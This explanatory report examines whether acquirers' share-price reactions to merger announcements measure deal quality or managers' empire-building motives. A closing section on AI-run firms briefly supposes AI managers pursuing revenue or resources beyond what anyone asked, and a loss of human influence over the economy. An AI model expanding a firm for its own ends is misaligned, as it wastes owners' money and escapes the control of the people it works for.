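If investors can tell good deals from bad ones, managers should drop the deals that investors dislike and complete the ones they like. Ben-David and colleagues tested this advice on deals after 2001 by comparing acquirers' average share returns over the next five years with those of similar firms.

| Market's reaction | Acquirer completed the deal | Acquirer withdrew |
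| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 30% | −15% | −35% |
| Best 30% | −1% | −16% |

Acquirers that dropped a badly received deal did 20 points worse than those that went ahead. Acquirers that completed a well-received deal did 15 points better than those that withdrew. Adding the two differences gives −5 points for following the market reaction, compared with +21 points for following the statistical model, calculated the same way.

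These differences don't show what would have happened if the managers had decided otherwise. A firm whose business is collapsing may have to abandon an acquisition, and its shares will do badly afterwards even if cancelling was the right decision. The results for completed deals mildly support the market's judgment, since well-received acquirers did 14 points better than badly received ones. The medians differed by only 5 points, though, so a minority of firms account for much of the 14-point gap.

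### What investors learn about the acquirer

Firms don't make acquisitions at random. A firm may buy a competitor because its own research has failed, or because a new chief executive has seen an opportunity. When it announces the deal, investors learn something about the firm as well as about the purchase. This effect is called revelation, and it means that the acquirer's dollar return has two parts:

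Dollar return = value of the deal to the acquirer + revision of the acquirer's standalone value

An acquirer's standalone value is what it would be worth without the deal. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion makes a $500 million purchase that will cost its shareholders $100 million. If the announcement also makes investors revise their estimate of the firm's standalone value by 1%, that revision changes the firm's value by $1 billion, ten times as much as the deal does.

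| Revision of standalone value | Value of the deal | Dollar return | Announcement return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1% | −$100 million | +$900 million | +0.9% |
| None | −$100 million | −$100 million | −0.1% |
| −1% | −$100 million | −$1.1 billion | −1.1% |

The deal is equally bad in all three cases. Someone who took the announcement return as a measure of the deal's value would conclude that the deal was excellent in the first case and that the firm had lost more than twice the purchase price in the last.

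Real deals give equally implausible values. When Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68 billion, its shares had an abnormal return of 2.42%, a gain of about $55 billion. Around its 2020 purchase of the security company CyberX for $160 million, the abnormal return was 2.25%, or $33.5 billion. If that gain measured the value of the deal, Microsoft paid about half a percent of what CyberX was worth.

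To see how common such results are, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that an acquirer can't gain or lose more than the price of the deal. Of 140 acquisitions by Cisco, 91% had dollar returns outside these limits. In the full sample, the share was about 27% for both well-received and badly received deals.

They also examined 2,141 withdrawn deals to see whether share prices recovered, as Moeller and colleagues had done for six deals with very large losses. The share price rose on news of the withdrawal in 53% of cases after a negative announcement return, only slightly above chance, and fell in 55% of cases after a positive one.

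Finally, they found that the size of the dollar return depended 6 to 13 times more on the acquirer's size than on the deal's. The deal mattered more when the target was relatively large, but even in mergers between firms of equal size, only about half of the information in the reaction was about the deal.

Ordinary daily noise could also explain these results, even if the deals revealed nothing about the acquirers. Noise can easily move a share price by 2% over three days. Because a 2% move is worth more dollars in a larger firm, dollar returns would grow with the acquirer's size even without an announcement. The Cisco and Microsoft examples show that the price reflects more than the deal, but not that investors learned anything about either company from the deal.

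Averaging over many deals reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of what announcements reveal about the acquirers if that news tends to be bad. If each acquirer loses 2% because its announcement reveals weak prospects, the average return will be 2 points too low however many deals a study includes.

Noise alone could also keep the correlations with outcomes very low. Three-day returns in the sample had a standard deviation of 6.6%. Suppose the difference between good and bad deals is typically 1% of the acquirer's value, and investors judge every deal perfectly. The correlation between the announcement return and the deal's true value would still be only about 0.15. If accounting outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with true value, the correlation between returns and outcomes would be 0.03, not far above the correlations Ben-David and colleagues found. Their evidence is therefore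 a much stronger reason to avoid judging individual deals by announcement returns than to doubt investors' judgment in general.

### Attempts to isolate the deal

Other economists have tried to measure the value of the deal separately from investors' revision of the acquirer's own value. *Do tender offers create value?* (Bhagat, Dong and colleagues, 2005) uses events during takeover contests. When a rival makes an offer, the first bidder becomes less likely to win, but investors have already learned whatever the first offer revealed. Suppose the rival's offer cuts the first bidder's chance of success from 90% to 40%, and the first bidder's shares rise by 1%. Since a 50-percentage-point fall in the chance of winning added 1%, the acquisition itself must have been worth about −2%.

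This works only if the rival's arrival doesn't change what investors think the target is worth. *Bidder's Gain* (2015) criticizes such methods for assuming that rivals appear independently of value. A second offer may well convince investors that the target is worth more than they had thought.

Bhagat and colleagues also scaled up announcement returns to allow for the chance that an offer fails. They estimated a combined gain of 7.3%, compared with 5.3% in an earlier study of tender offers that used plain announcement returns. They could not reject the hypothesis that acquirers pay fair prices on average. Humphery-Jenner and colleagues object that scaling the return doesn't remove the part that comes from revelation.

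Wang (2018), in *Bid Anticipation, Information Revelation, and Merger Gains*, built a mathematical model of firms that decide whether to buy, sell or stay independent, and fitted it to American data from 1980 to 2012. In the model, a firm may acquire another because its own productivity has jumped, which is good news, or because its growth prospects have worsened, which is bad news. Investors can't see which, so they revise the share price according to what is more likely. The estimates for a typical acquirer follow the formula above:

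−1% announcement return = +4% from the deal − 5% from revelation

Investors may also have priced in some of the deal's value before the announcement. Wang estimates that the existence of a merger market adds about 13% to the value of acquirers. In Wang's model, uncertainty about the gains from the deal accounts for only 30% of the variation in announcement returns, and what the deal reveals about the acquirer accounts for most of the rest. Large firms have lower returns in the model because their acquisitions more often reveal bad news, not because they make worse acquisitions.

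Wang infers the −5% revision by fitting the data to a model in which firms maximize their value. The results show that sensible acquisitions could produce the negative returns that economists have blamed on bad managers, but they don't prove that this is what happened. Wang reports that the main results also hold when the model includes self-interested and overconfident managers.

Humphery-Jenner and colleagues compared failed bids with successful ones instead of using a model. They reasoned that a failed bid reveals as much about the acquirer as a successful one, so any difference in returns should come from the deal. They studied about 1,800 bids that regulators reviewed, because regulators often stop deals for reasons unrelated to the acquirer's prospects. Acquirers whose bids failed earned returns 13 percentage points lower than those whose bids succeeded, measured from 60 trading days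 before the announcement to two days after the outcome. The difference would be worth about $358 million to the average acquirer.

They also found signs that a bid reveals information about the acquirer itself. Acquirers had lower returns during the bid if they had invested heavily three years earlier or had a high Tobin's q beforehand, as though investors took the bid to mean that the firm's own growth was ending.

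The 13-point difference probably overstates the value of the deals. The regulator's objection may itself be bad news, because it can rule out later acquisitions too. Share returns in the days around the outcome did not differ significantly between failed and successful bids. The gap therefore opened gradually, over a long window in which many other things could affect the price. Some of the gain from successful bids may also come from market power, which would enrich shareholders at customers' expense.

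Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2018), in *Winning by Losing*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared firms that won takeover contests with the rival bidders that lost. The two groups' shares moved closely together in the three years before the contest, which suggests that the losers' later performance is a good guide to how the winners would have done without the deal. Over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did 24% worse than the losers'.

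Announcement returns did not predict the winners' later losses. The winners' returns were close to zero on average, and contests with better market reactions did not have better results. Accounting profits would not have shown the losses either, because the winners' and losers' operating cash flows stayed similar after the merger. The clearest difference was in net debt, which rose from 12% to 20% of market value for the winners but hardly changed for the losers. If Malmendier and colleagues are right, the accounting measures in the test of 47,000 deals can also miss large losses.

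Their main results come from only 119 bids in long contests. The losses were concentrated before 2000, and the estimate for later contests is positive but not statistically significant. Contests are also unusual, with competing bids in only 8% of the sample used by Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, who exclude them. The two studies therefore describe different acquisitions. The winner's curse should be worst when an acquirer beats a determined rival, while an acquirer without rivals may get a bargain. Both results could therefore be true, and neither provides a single correction that applies to every announcement return.

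### Short sellers and statistical bias

An acquirer's share price can also fall because of trading that doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the deal. In 2004, Mark Mitchell, Todd Pulvino and Erik Stafford pointed to merger arbitrage, in which investors bet that an announced deal will close.

Suppose an acquirer offers one of its own shares, worth $25, for each share of the target, which trades at $24. An arbitrageur buys a target share for $24 and sells a borrowed acquirer share for $25. If the deal closes, the target share is exchanged for an acquirer share, which the arbitrageur returns to the lender. The profit is $1 however the acquirer's price has moved. When many arbitrageurs do this at once, their sales can push the acquirer's price down.

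Price pressure from arbitrageurs' sales of the acquirer's shares should arise mainly when the acquirer pays for a listed target with shares. These deals also have the worst announcement returns. The pressure should be temporary, because arbitrageurs don't need to sell more once they have taken their positions. But it can't explain why announcement returns aren't linked to deal outcomes, because Ben-David and colleagues found that the returns were no more reliable for private targets, whose shares arbitrageurs can't buy.

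*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) also shows that event studies give biased answers if their model of normal returns is wrong, as it almost certainly is. The bias is largest over long periods, in volatile markets, and when the events tend to happen under particular market conditions.

Suppose a share's true beta is 1.5 but the researcher uses 1.2. If the market rises by 0.5% during the window, the abnormal return is wrong by only 0.15 percentage points. If the market falls by 6% in a day, as it did during the 2008 financial crisis, the error is 1.8 points, which is larger than most average effects in acquisition research. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reexamined a study of political connections during that crisis and found that the apparent effect of the connections disappeared when they compared the firms with portfolios chosen to match their earlier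 returns.

The criticism mostly doesn't apply to announcement returns. When the window is short and the events are spread randomly over time, the usual methods give much the same results as better ones. Mergers come in waves, so their timing isn't fully random, but a wrong beta has little effect on the return measured over three ordinary trading days.

Long-run returns are much less reliable, including some that researchers use to criticize announcement returns. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that acquirers' poor performance over several years depended heavily on the choice of model. They also warn against comparing the compounded return of one share with that of a diversified portfolio. A share that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average yearly return of zero, but its owner has lost 25%. A portfolio fluctuates less and so loses less in this way, which makes the single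 share look worse even if the acquisition had no effect.

Ben-David and colleagues use compounded five-year returns of this kind in their test of obeying the market. Comparing two groups of acquirers partly cancels out the bias, but not if firms that withdraw have more volatile shares than those that go ahead. For long-run questions, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer natural experiments such as close takeover contests.

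### The case for announcement returns

The article's journal version appeared only in 2026, so researchers who rely on announcement returns have had little time to publish replies. Older evidence supports the measure but is limited. Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach reported in 1992 that, among acquisitions that firms later sold, the 37 sold at a loss had worse announcement returns than the 71 sold at a gain. Another study from the same year linked announcement returns to later cash flow in 42 large mergers. In Mitchell and Lehn's data from the 1980s, even firms that never became takeover targets had lower announcement returns on the acquisitions they later sold.

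These samples are small, and they come from a period in which Ben-David and colleagues also found a link between announcement returns and short-term operating performance. Announcement returns may have been a better measure of deal quality then. Later European studies, which were equally small, found no significant relationship.

The extreme losses of 1998–2001 provide more recent support. Those acquirers' shares later did far worse than similar firms', so investors were right to react badly and, if anything, reacted too little. But overvaluation of the acquirers explains this underperformance at least as well as bad deals do, and the announcement return would measure deal quality only if bad deals were the explanation.

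A better defence is that the accounting outcomes are themselves poor measures of value. If a firm that earns 20% on its assets buys a business that earns 10%, and investors require 8%, the purchase makes shareholders richer but lowers the firm's average return on assets. Return on assets can also rise after a failed purchase, because writing it off leaves fewer assets on the books and the same profit becomes a higher percentage of them.

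Goodwill impairment has other weaknesses. Managers have some freedom over when to admit a loss, and a recession can force a write-down on a deal that was sensible when the firms agreed to it. Large acquirers can hide a failing purchase more easily because the accounting test often applies to a whole division, whose other businesses may be doing well. This could partly explain why large acquirers had good outcomes despite low announcement returns.

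Ben-David and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They counted only large write-downs, which are hard to hide, and found the same result for targets that were large relative to the acquirer. Firms' shares fell 2.8% on average when they reported the write-downs, so investors didn't regard them as mere bookkeeping. Their case is also stronger because several imperfect measures from different sources agreed with one another but not with the announcement return.

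### Which earlier findings lose force?

If announcement returns are a poor measure of deal quality, claims about which deals create value are the most doubtful. In a 2026 summary of the article, Ben-David singles out three beliefs that rest mainly on these returns: that cash deals beat share deals, that private targets are better than listed ones, and that small acquirers do better than large ones. The outcomes measured in the article contradict the first and third beliefs but support the second, since deals for private targets also turned out better.

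Estimates that multiply or divide announcement returns can also be wrong if the announcement reveals news about the acquirer apart from the deal. The multipliers used to correct for investors anticipating a serial acquirer's deals enlarge the effect of any such news along with the value of the deal. Schneider and Spalt's estimate of an 8.3-cent loss per dollar spent on listed targets assumes that the whole average reaction comes from the deal.

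Comparisons between groups of managers are safer, but only if investors learn equally good or bad news about the acquirers from each group's announcements. That is doubtful for many tests of empire-building. Investors may learn more bad news from an acquisition by a cash-rich firm with few projects than from one by a growing firm, even if both deals are equally good. The same problem affects comparisons of overconfident chief executives with others, and of firms with strong and weak takeover defences.

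Acquirers with growth bonuses had announcement returns 0.85 percentage points lower than others, and the additional deals they made were mostly worth less than 2% of the acquirer's value. If the deal alone explained the gap, a purchase of that size would have to add at least 42 cents less value per dollar spent than other acquirers' deals. It seems more likely that part of the gap reflects what investors learned about the acquirer.

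What investors learn from a deal's announcement may be evidence of empire-building. Suppose a firm with $1 billion of spare cash spends $50 million on an unrelated business, and the firm's value falls by $200 million. The purchase can't have lost that much, but investors may have concluded that the managers will spend the rest of the cash in the same way. The fall would then overstate the loss on this deal but still be a fair judgment of the managers. But the price would also fall if investors had concluded that the firm's main business was in decline, which wouldn't be evidence of the managers' motives.

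Evidence that doesn't use share prices is unaffected. It includes the size and timing of acquisitions under growth bonuses, the sell-offs by takeover targets and their new owners in the 1980s, and the rise in chief executives' pay after mergers.

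## How much can one firm's record of announcement returns reveal?

A firm's announcement returns are weak evidence of how good its acquisitions are, and even weaker evidence of its managers' motives. Some acquirers have persistently better returns than others, but the differences are small compared with ordinary share-price movements. Under simple assumptions, it takes about 75 deals to show that a firm loses 1% on its average acquisition, and empire-building remains unlikely even after the firm's share price falls on five announcements in a row.

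### Do the same firms keep doing well or badly?

If some managers are habitually bad at acquisitions, a poor return on one deal should predict a poor return on the next. Jaffe, Pedersen and Voetmann (2013), in *Skill differences in corporate acquisitions*, found this pattern only when the same chief executive made both deals. The next return was 1.02 percentage points higher when an executive's last return was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

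Very little of the difference between two acquirers' last announcement returns carries over to their next deals. In the 2009 working paper *Skill in Corporate Acquisitions*, the standard deviation of these executives' returns was 6.4%. Executives one standard deviation above and below the mean therefore differed by almost 13 points on their last deals, but only about 8% of that gap reappeared on their next ones. Returns persisted even less across all 11,797 deals by firms that had bought before. The tenth of firms with the worst last returns had lost an average of 10.6% but gained 0.2% on their next deal, while the best tenth had gained 15.3% and then gained 1.5%.

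Jaffe and colleagues found that once they knew the return on an executive's last deal, the average return on earlier deals did not help predict the return on the next one. This is odd if the returns reflect a stable skill, because an average should be less noisy than a single return.

In *Extraordinary acquirers*, Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015) reported a much stronger result for 12,491 American deals from 1990 to 2011. The usual traits, such as the acquirer's size, the type of target and the form of payment, explained about 6% of the variation in returns. The acquirer's identity alone explained 46%.

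Chance alone would produce most of the 46%, even if the firms were identical. The sample has only about three deals per firm, so a model that gives each firm its own average will fit the data well, and it will fit any firm with a single deal perfectly. The table compares the results with the fit expected from chance, which is roughly the number of firms divided by the number of deals.

| Acquirers included | Deals per firm | Explained by firm identity | Expected from chance | Firm identity, adjusted for chance | Usual traits, adjusted for chance |
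| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.0 | 46.0% | 33% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| At least two deals in three years | 4.2 | 29.8% | 24% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| At least five deals in three years | 7.8 | 15.0% | 13% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Among frequent acquirers, the only ones with a record long enough to judge, firm identity explains slightly less of the variation in announcement returns than the usual traits do. The firm effect is probably not just a statistical artefact, though, because it typically disappeared when Golubov and colleagues randomly shuffled the deals among firms a thousand times.

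The 2.6% figure gives a way to judge a single firm. If s is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between firms, then the share of a firm's average over n deals that we should expect to last is:

Lasting share = n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

For eight deals and s = 2.6%, about 18% of the gap between a firm's average announcement return and other firms' can be expected to last. If a firm's eight acquisitions have averaged 3 percentage points worse than other firms', the best estimate of its lasting disadvantage is about half a point. The firm would need about 37 deals before half of the gap could be expected to last.

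Golubov and colleagues also found that good records predict later returns better than bad ones do. This makes the returns less useful for detecting empire-builders, who should be among the acquirers with persistently bad returns. Unlike Jaffe and colleagues, they found some persistence after a change of chief executive. Neither result is secure, because the samples were small, with 393 deals that followed a change in one study and 104 firms in the other. If a record reflects the chief executive rather than the firm, it is of little use for judging the firm once that person leaves.

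Even a firm's rank depends on the method. Cisco's average return in this sample was −1.05%, but Golubov and colleagues estimated its firm effect at +9.94%, among the ten highest for frequent acquirers. They compared Cisco's returns with those predicted from its size, valuation and types of deal, and very large firms have low predicted returns.

### Is persistence an American phenomenon?

Karolyi and colleagues looked for persistence in announcement returns worldwide, using 49,239 deals from 2000 to 2018. They sorted serial acquirers into fifths by their average return over three years, then followed their deals over the next five years.

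| Acquirers' home | Worst fifth's later return | Best fifth's later return | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +1.12% | +3.17% | 2.06 points |
| Other countries | +2.70% | +3.44% | 0.75 points |

Persistence is weaker outside the United States, but the conclusion that it is uniquely American is too strong. The gap between the best and worst acquirers is much smaller elsewhere but still statistically significant. The best acquirers did about equally well everywhere, and the gap is wider in the United States because the worst American firms did worse than the worst firms elsewhere.

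These poor acquirers kept buying about as often as the best ones, but their later deals still earned average returns of about 1% over the 11 days around the announcement. Judging by the market's reaction, their shareholders would not have been better off if the firms had stopped, even though the continued buying looks like empire-building.

Outside the United States, the gap over three years was 3.1 points among high-technology acquirers and 0.7 points among others. Managers' motives are unlikely to differ that much between industries, so characteristics of the businesses or their targets probably explain part of the persistence.

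### Persistence without skill or motive

Firms tend to repeat the same kind of deal. In Jaffe and colleagues' sample, 46% of chief executives whose last target was a listed firm bought another listed firm next, compared with 24% of those whose last target was a private firm or subsidiary. Since acquirers of listed firms usually have lower returns, this habit alone gives some firms persistently low returns. When Golubov and colleagues controlled for traits such as whether the target was listed, the gap between the best and worst frequent acquirers over five years shrank from 1.07 points to 0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

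Two firms that gain the same amount per dollar spent will have persistently different returns if one buys larger targets relative to its own size, because of the scaling that Schneider and Spalt describe. Returns can also differ because investors expect some firms' deals more than others'.

Some firms own assets that make other businesses more valuable. Golubov and colleagues give the example of Facebook, whose huge user base may have let it gain more from Instagram and WhatsApp than another buyer could. Such a firm can have high returns even if its managers have no special talent for choosing targets. Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov conclude in *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (2026) that synergies have grown but become less specific to the acquirer, so this advantage may matter less now.

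A firm that makes one good deal by luck may also find it easier to raise money for the next, and targets may resist it less.

If managers habitually overpaid, we might expect their premiums to persist too. Jaffe and colleagues tested this on 999 purchases of listed firms and found that the premium on one deal did not predict the premium on the next.

### How many deals would it take?

Suppose that a share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% and are independent of each other. The standard deviation of the three-day return is then 2% × √3, or about 3.5%. Suppose also that the firm's acquisitions lower its value by 1% on average.

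We want a test that wrongly flags only 5% of firms whose true average is zero, but has an 80% chance of catching this one. Statisticians call the 80% the test's power. To meet the first condition, the firm's average return must be at least 1.64 standard errors below zero before we flag it. To meet the second, the true average must lie another 0.84 standard errors below that line. The standard error is 3.46% divided by the square root of the number of deals, n, so:

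1% = (1.64 + 0.84) × 3.46% / √n

This gives an n of about 75. A firm that made five acquisitions a year would need 15 years to reach that number, and it would probably have changed chief executives by then.

Actual returns vary more than the assumed 2% a day, because deals differ in value and their announcements often coincide with other news. The last column uses the 6.4% that Jaffe and colleagues found.

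| True average return | Deals needed if the standard deviation is 3.5% | Deals needed if it is 6.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1% | 75 | 254 |
| −2% | 19 | 64 |
| −3% | 9 | 29 |

The frequent acquirers in Golubov and colleagues' sample made about eight deals each. With eight deals and a standard deviation of 6.4%, the test would detect a true average return of −1% only about 11% of the time, and one of −3% about 37% of the time. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a firm's acquisitions were good.

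The loss is even harder to detect when investors anticipate the deal. If they already think the deal is 80% likely, only a fifth of the loss appears at the announcement, and the number of deals needed to detect it rises 25-fold, from 75 to almost 1,900.

### False alarms

An observer may notice, without running a formal test, that a firm's shares fall whenever it announces an acquisition. How strongly they should suspect empire-building depends on how common empire-builders are and how often other firms' shares fall when they announce acquisitions.

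Assume, again only for illustration, that 10% of acquirers are empire-builders. Their shares fall at 65% of announcements, while other acquirers' shares fall at 50%. After one fall, the probability that the firm is an empire-builder is:

(0.10 × 0.65) / (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 13%

Each further fall multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.50, or 1.3, provided that the falls are independent.

| Falls in a row | Probability of empire-building |
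| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 9 | 54% |

Among 1,000 such firms with five deals each, about 40 would have their shares fall at all five announcements. Only about 12 of these would be empire-builders. Looking for five straight falls would miss the other 88 empire-builders, because their shares rose at least once.

The result depends heavily on how often ordinary acquirers' shares fall. In Hansen and Lott's study, the acquirer's return was negative in 65% of bids for listed targets. If a firm buys only listed targets and 65% is the normal rate for such deals, five falls are no evidence of empire-building unless empire-builders' shares fall even more often. The falls also may not be independent. If investors are gradually learning that the firm's main business is in decline, several announcements in a row may convey the same bad news.

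### Which other facts would help?

Each deal should be compared with others that have a similar type of target, form of payment and relative target size, which removes the most obvious false alarms. The statistical model that Ben-David and colleagues built from these characteristics predicted outcomes better than the announcement return did.

The premium helps show how much of an acquirer's loss could come from overpayment. If an acquirer pays cash for a correctly priced target and loses much more than the premium, overpayment can't explain the whole loss. But managers may still have overpaid at a normal premium, because even a modest premium is too high for a target that brings no synergies.

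How an acquired business fares later is better evidence than announcement returns, if its results can be separated from those of the rest of the firm. *Can Deal Failure Be Predicted* notes that common performance measures describe the whole firm, and uses hand-collected outcomes for individual deals instead. Separating the results is especially hard for serial acquirers, because a change in profits could come from any of several purchases. In Golubov and colleagues' sample, three-quarters of the deals came from firms that made at least two within three years.

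Write-downs can often be traced to one purchase, but a single write-down in a long record means little. Ben-David and colleagues found large write-downs within five years for about 15% of the deals they could check. At that rate, if write-downs were independent, a firm with eight such acquisitions would have a 73% chance of at least one. The chance of four or more would be only about 2%, though a recession could cause several at once.

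A resale gives an actual price for the business, and the acquirer's managers have less control over that price than over the date of a write-down. The price matters more than the fact of the sale, because firms also sell businesses that have done well. It should be compared with what the acquirer paid and later invested, and with how similar businesses changed in value over the same period.

A single fact of another kind could outweigh several share-price reactions. Suppose that empire-builders are three times as likely as other acquirers to resell a business at a large loss. If a firm's share price had fallen on five deal announcements, one such resale would raise the probability that it is an empire-builder from 29% to 55%, about as much as four more falls would.

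An overconfident manager, like an empire-builder, would make purchases that end in write-downs and resales at a loss. To tell the two apart, it helps to know whether the manager's bonus counted sales from acquired firms, and whether the manager was buying or selling the firm's shares when the deals were made.

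## Could share-price reactions expose an AI-run firm that buys growth for its own sake?

Share-price reactions are unlikely to expose an AI-run firm that buys growth for its own sake any time soon. The businesses AI runs in late 2026 are small and privately owned, so they have no share price. If AI ran a listed firm, the firm's announcement returns would be useful only if it grew through large acquisitions and investors judged those deals independently of the AI. Even then, the returns would reflect harm to shareholders but could miss harm to other people.

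### AI-run businesses in late 2026

The startup Andon Labs puts AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in charge of small businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how it started around mid-2025 with a vending machine at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. It has since opened a shop in the same city, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. A lead agent runs each business and passes tasks such as purchasing to other agents. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

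Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said the vending machine soon did so well that it became a bit boring. The larger businesses have struggled. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often costs at least as much as the day's revenue. SFGate visited the San Francisco shop and found no customers and fast-growing losses, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

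People still make some decisions. Andon Labs, not the AI, formally employs the shop's workers. After one of them arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, the AI recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

Another startup, Skyfall AI, buys existing businesses for its AI to run. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double its revenue within six months, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. By November it had bought three. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue has risen 127.7% at one and is 3% lower at another than when Skyfall bought it. Neither figure shows whether the business makes money, since an AI can raise revenue by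 spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. According to Skyfall AI's own announcement, a human owner still sets the direction and makes the most important decisions.

No listed firm appears to be run by AI. The law is one obstacle. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated, requires directors to be human. They propose a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run. Even under current law, though, a human board could approve whatever acquisitions an AI recommends. Such a firm would be AI-run in practice, and outsiders might not know.

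Simulations give a better idea of how well AI can manage a firm. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and had to set prices, advertise, fund research and negotiate with large customers. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best run with more than $1 million. None did as well as a program that followed fixed rules.

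*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight simulated firms in the same market, each run by a different model. It then replaced one model at a time with a fixed-rule program to measure that model's effect on its own firm and its rivals. Three of the eight models made money on average.

| Model | Average result | Own firm, compared with the fixed-rule program | Seven rivals together, compared with the fixed-rule program |
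| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$116,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | +$132,000 | −$221,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$23,000 | +$134,000 |

The other five models lost between $115,000 and $435,000 on average. The fixed-rule program lost $47,000, so the best models beat it here, although the two simulations are too different to compare directly.

The two simulations test whether an AI can run a business. They don't let the model buy another firm, and they score it on money rather than size, so they don't test whether it would buy growth for its own sake.

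### Why AI-run firms might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy serves people partly because it needs their labour and judgment. Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so firms have a reason to provide those things. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. People also influence firms by going on strike, boycotting products or choosing where to work. If AI replaced most human labour and decision-making, people would lose much of this influence.

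This could happen without anyone intending it. Even reluctant owners may hand over more decisions to AI, because a firm that keeps close human oversight may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which the economy keeps growing but more and more of its activity, such as building vast computing infrastructure, serves AI operations instead of human needs.

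An AI-run firm that bought other firms only to become larger would be one example of growth that serves nobody. But the wider concern doesn't depend on bad acquisitions, because the firms that Kulveit and colleagues worry about could be highly profitable, and their share prices could rise the whole time.

### Would AI managers overpay?

AI managers could lose money on acquisitions through the winner's curse, as human managers do. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested this in simulated auctions for an item worth the same to every bidder. Each bidder saw only an estimate of the item's value, which could be up to 20 too high or too low. With four bidders, the highest estimate is on average 12 above the true value, and with seven it is 15 above, so a bidder should allow for a larger error when there are more rivals.

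The researchers told the language model GPT-4o to maximize its expected profit. The table shows how the winners did when they paid their own bid and when they paid only the second-highest bid.

| Bidders | Average profit, winner pays own bid | Winners who made a profit | Average profit, winner pays second-highest bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 |
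| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

The item was worth 24.5 on average, so the winner among seven bidders lost more than a fifth of the item's value when it paid its own bid. Human bidders in similar experiments also lost more when they faced more rivals.

The newest model in the study, GPT-5-mini, did better but still made substantial errors. When bidders knew what the item was worth to them, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly the theoretically recommended amount. When bidders had only noisy estimates and the winner paid its own bid, GPT-5-mini missed the recommended amount by about half as much as GPT-4o did. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5-mini's release in August 2025, and these results may not apply to them.

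Training can largely prevent such errors, at least in simple settings. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, trained small bidding programs (not language models) by having them compete against themselves in simulated takeover contests. After training with the two best methods, a program could have improved its average result by only about 0.015 by changing its strategy. After training with a less successful method, it could have gained about 0.5.

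The goal used in training matters as much as the method. Naboulsi scored these programs on their own profit minus their rival's. Suppose a bidder can buy a target at a loss of $1 million or let its rival buy it at a gain of $5 million. A bidder scored on its own profit alone will let the rival win, but one scored on the difference will overpay, because −$1 million is a better score than −$5 million. Its shareholders would lose money even though it had valued the target correctly.

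An AI has no bonus to gain from a larger firm, but people may instruct or train it to pursue growth. Skyfall's goal of doubling revenue resembles the sales targets that Bakke and colleagues linked to extra acquisitions, and an AI with such a target could meet it by buying another firm and adding its sales. An AI trained on simulations that reward revenue might also keep pursuing revenue when nobody has asked for it. Arbel and colleagues add that almost any goal requires resources such as money, energy and computing power, which could lead an AI to expand a firm even if growth isn't its goal. But needing resources would also give the AI a reason not to overpay, since a bad acquisition wastes them.

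We have little direct evidence about how AI managers treat growth. In another simulation, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, asked five models, most of them small, to move money between a firm's divisions. One common failure was excessive caution when the situation was unclear, the opposite of what we would expect from an empire-builder. But the models could only divide a fixed budget, so the test could not show whether they would try to expand the firm.

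If AI managers became much better than people at valuing targets, repeated losses would be harder to explain as honest mistakes and would be stronger evidence that the AI was pursuing growth for its own sake. The auction results suggest we shouldn't assume AI managers are that good yet. For now, a fall in the share price could reflect either a valuation error or a growth goal, just as it can reflect hubris or empire-building in a human manager.

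### What the signal would need to work

Share prices can provide this signal only if the firm's shares trade on an exchange. Private owners don't get it, but they also need it less, because they can read the accounts and ask the AI why it made a purchase. The signal would matter most for a large listed firm with many outside shareholders who can't do this.

The deals must also be large enough to move the share price. If an AI-run firm worth $10 billion buys small businesses for $10 million each and wastes a fifth of the price every time, each deal lowers the firm's value by only 0.02%. Detecting an average loss that small would take about 184,000 deals, under the same assumptions that require 75 deals to detect a loss of 1%. Yet just 200 such deals would cost shareholders $400 million.

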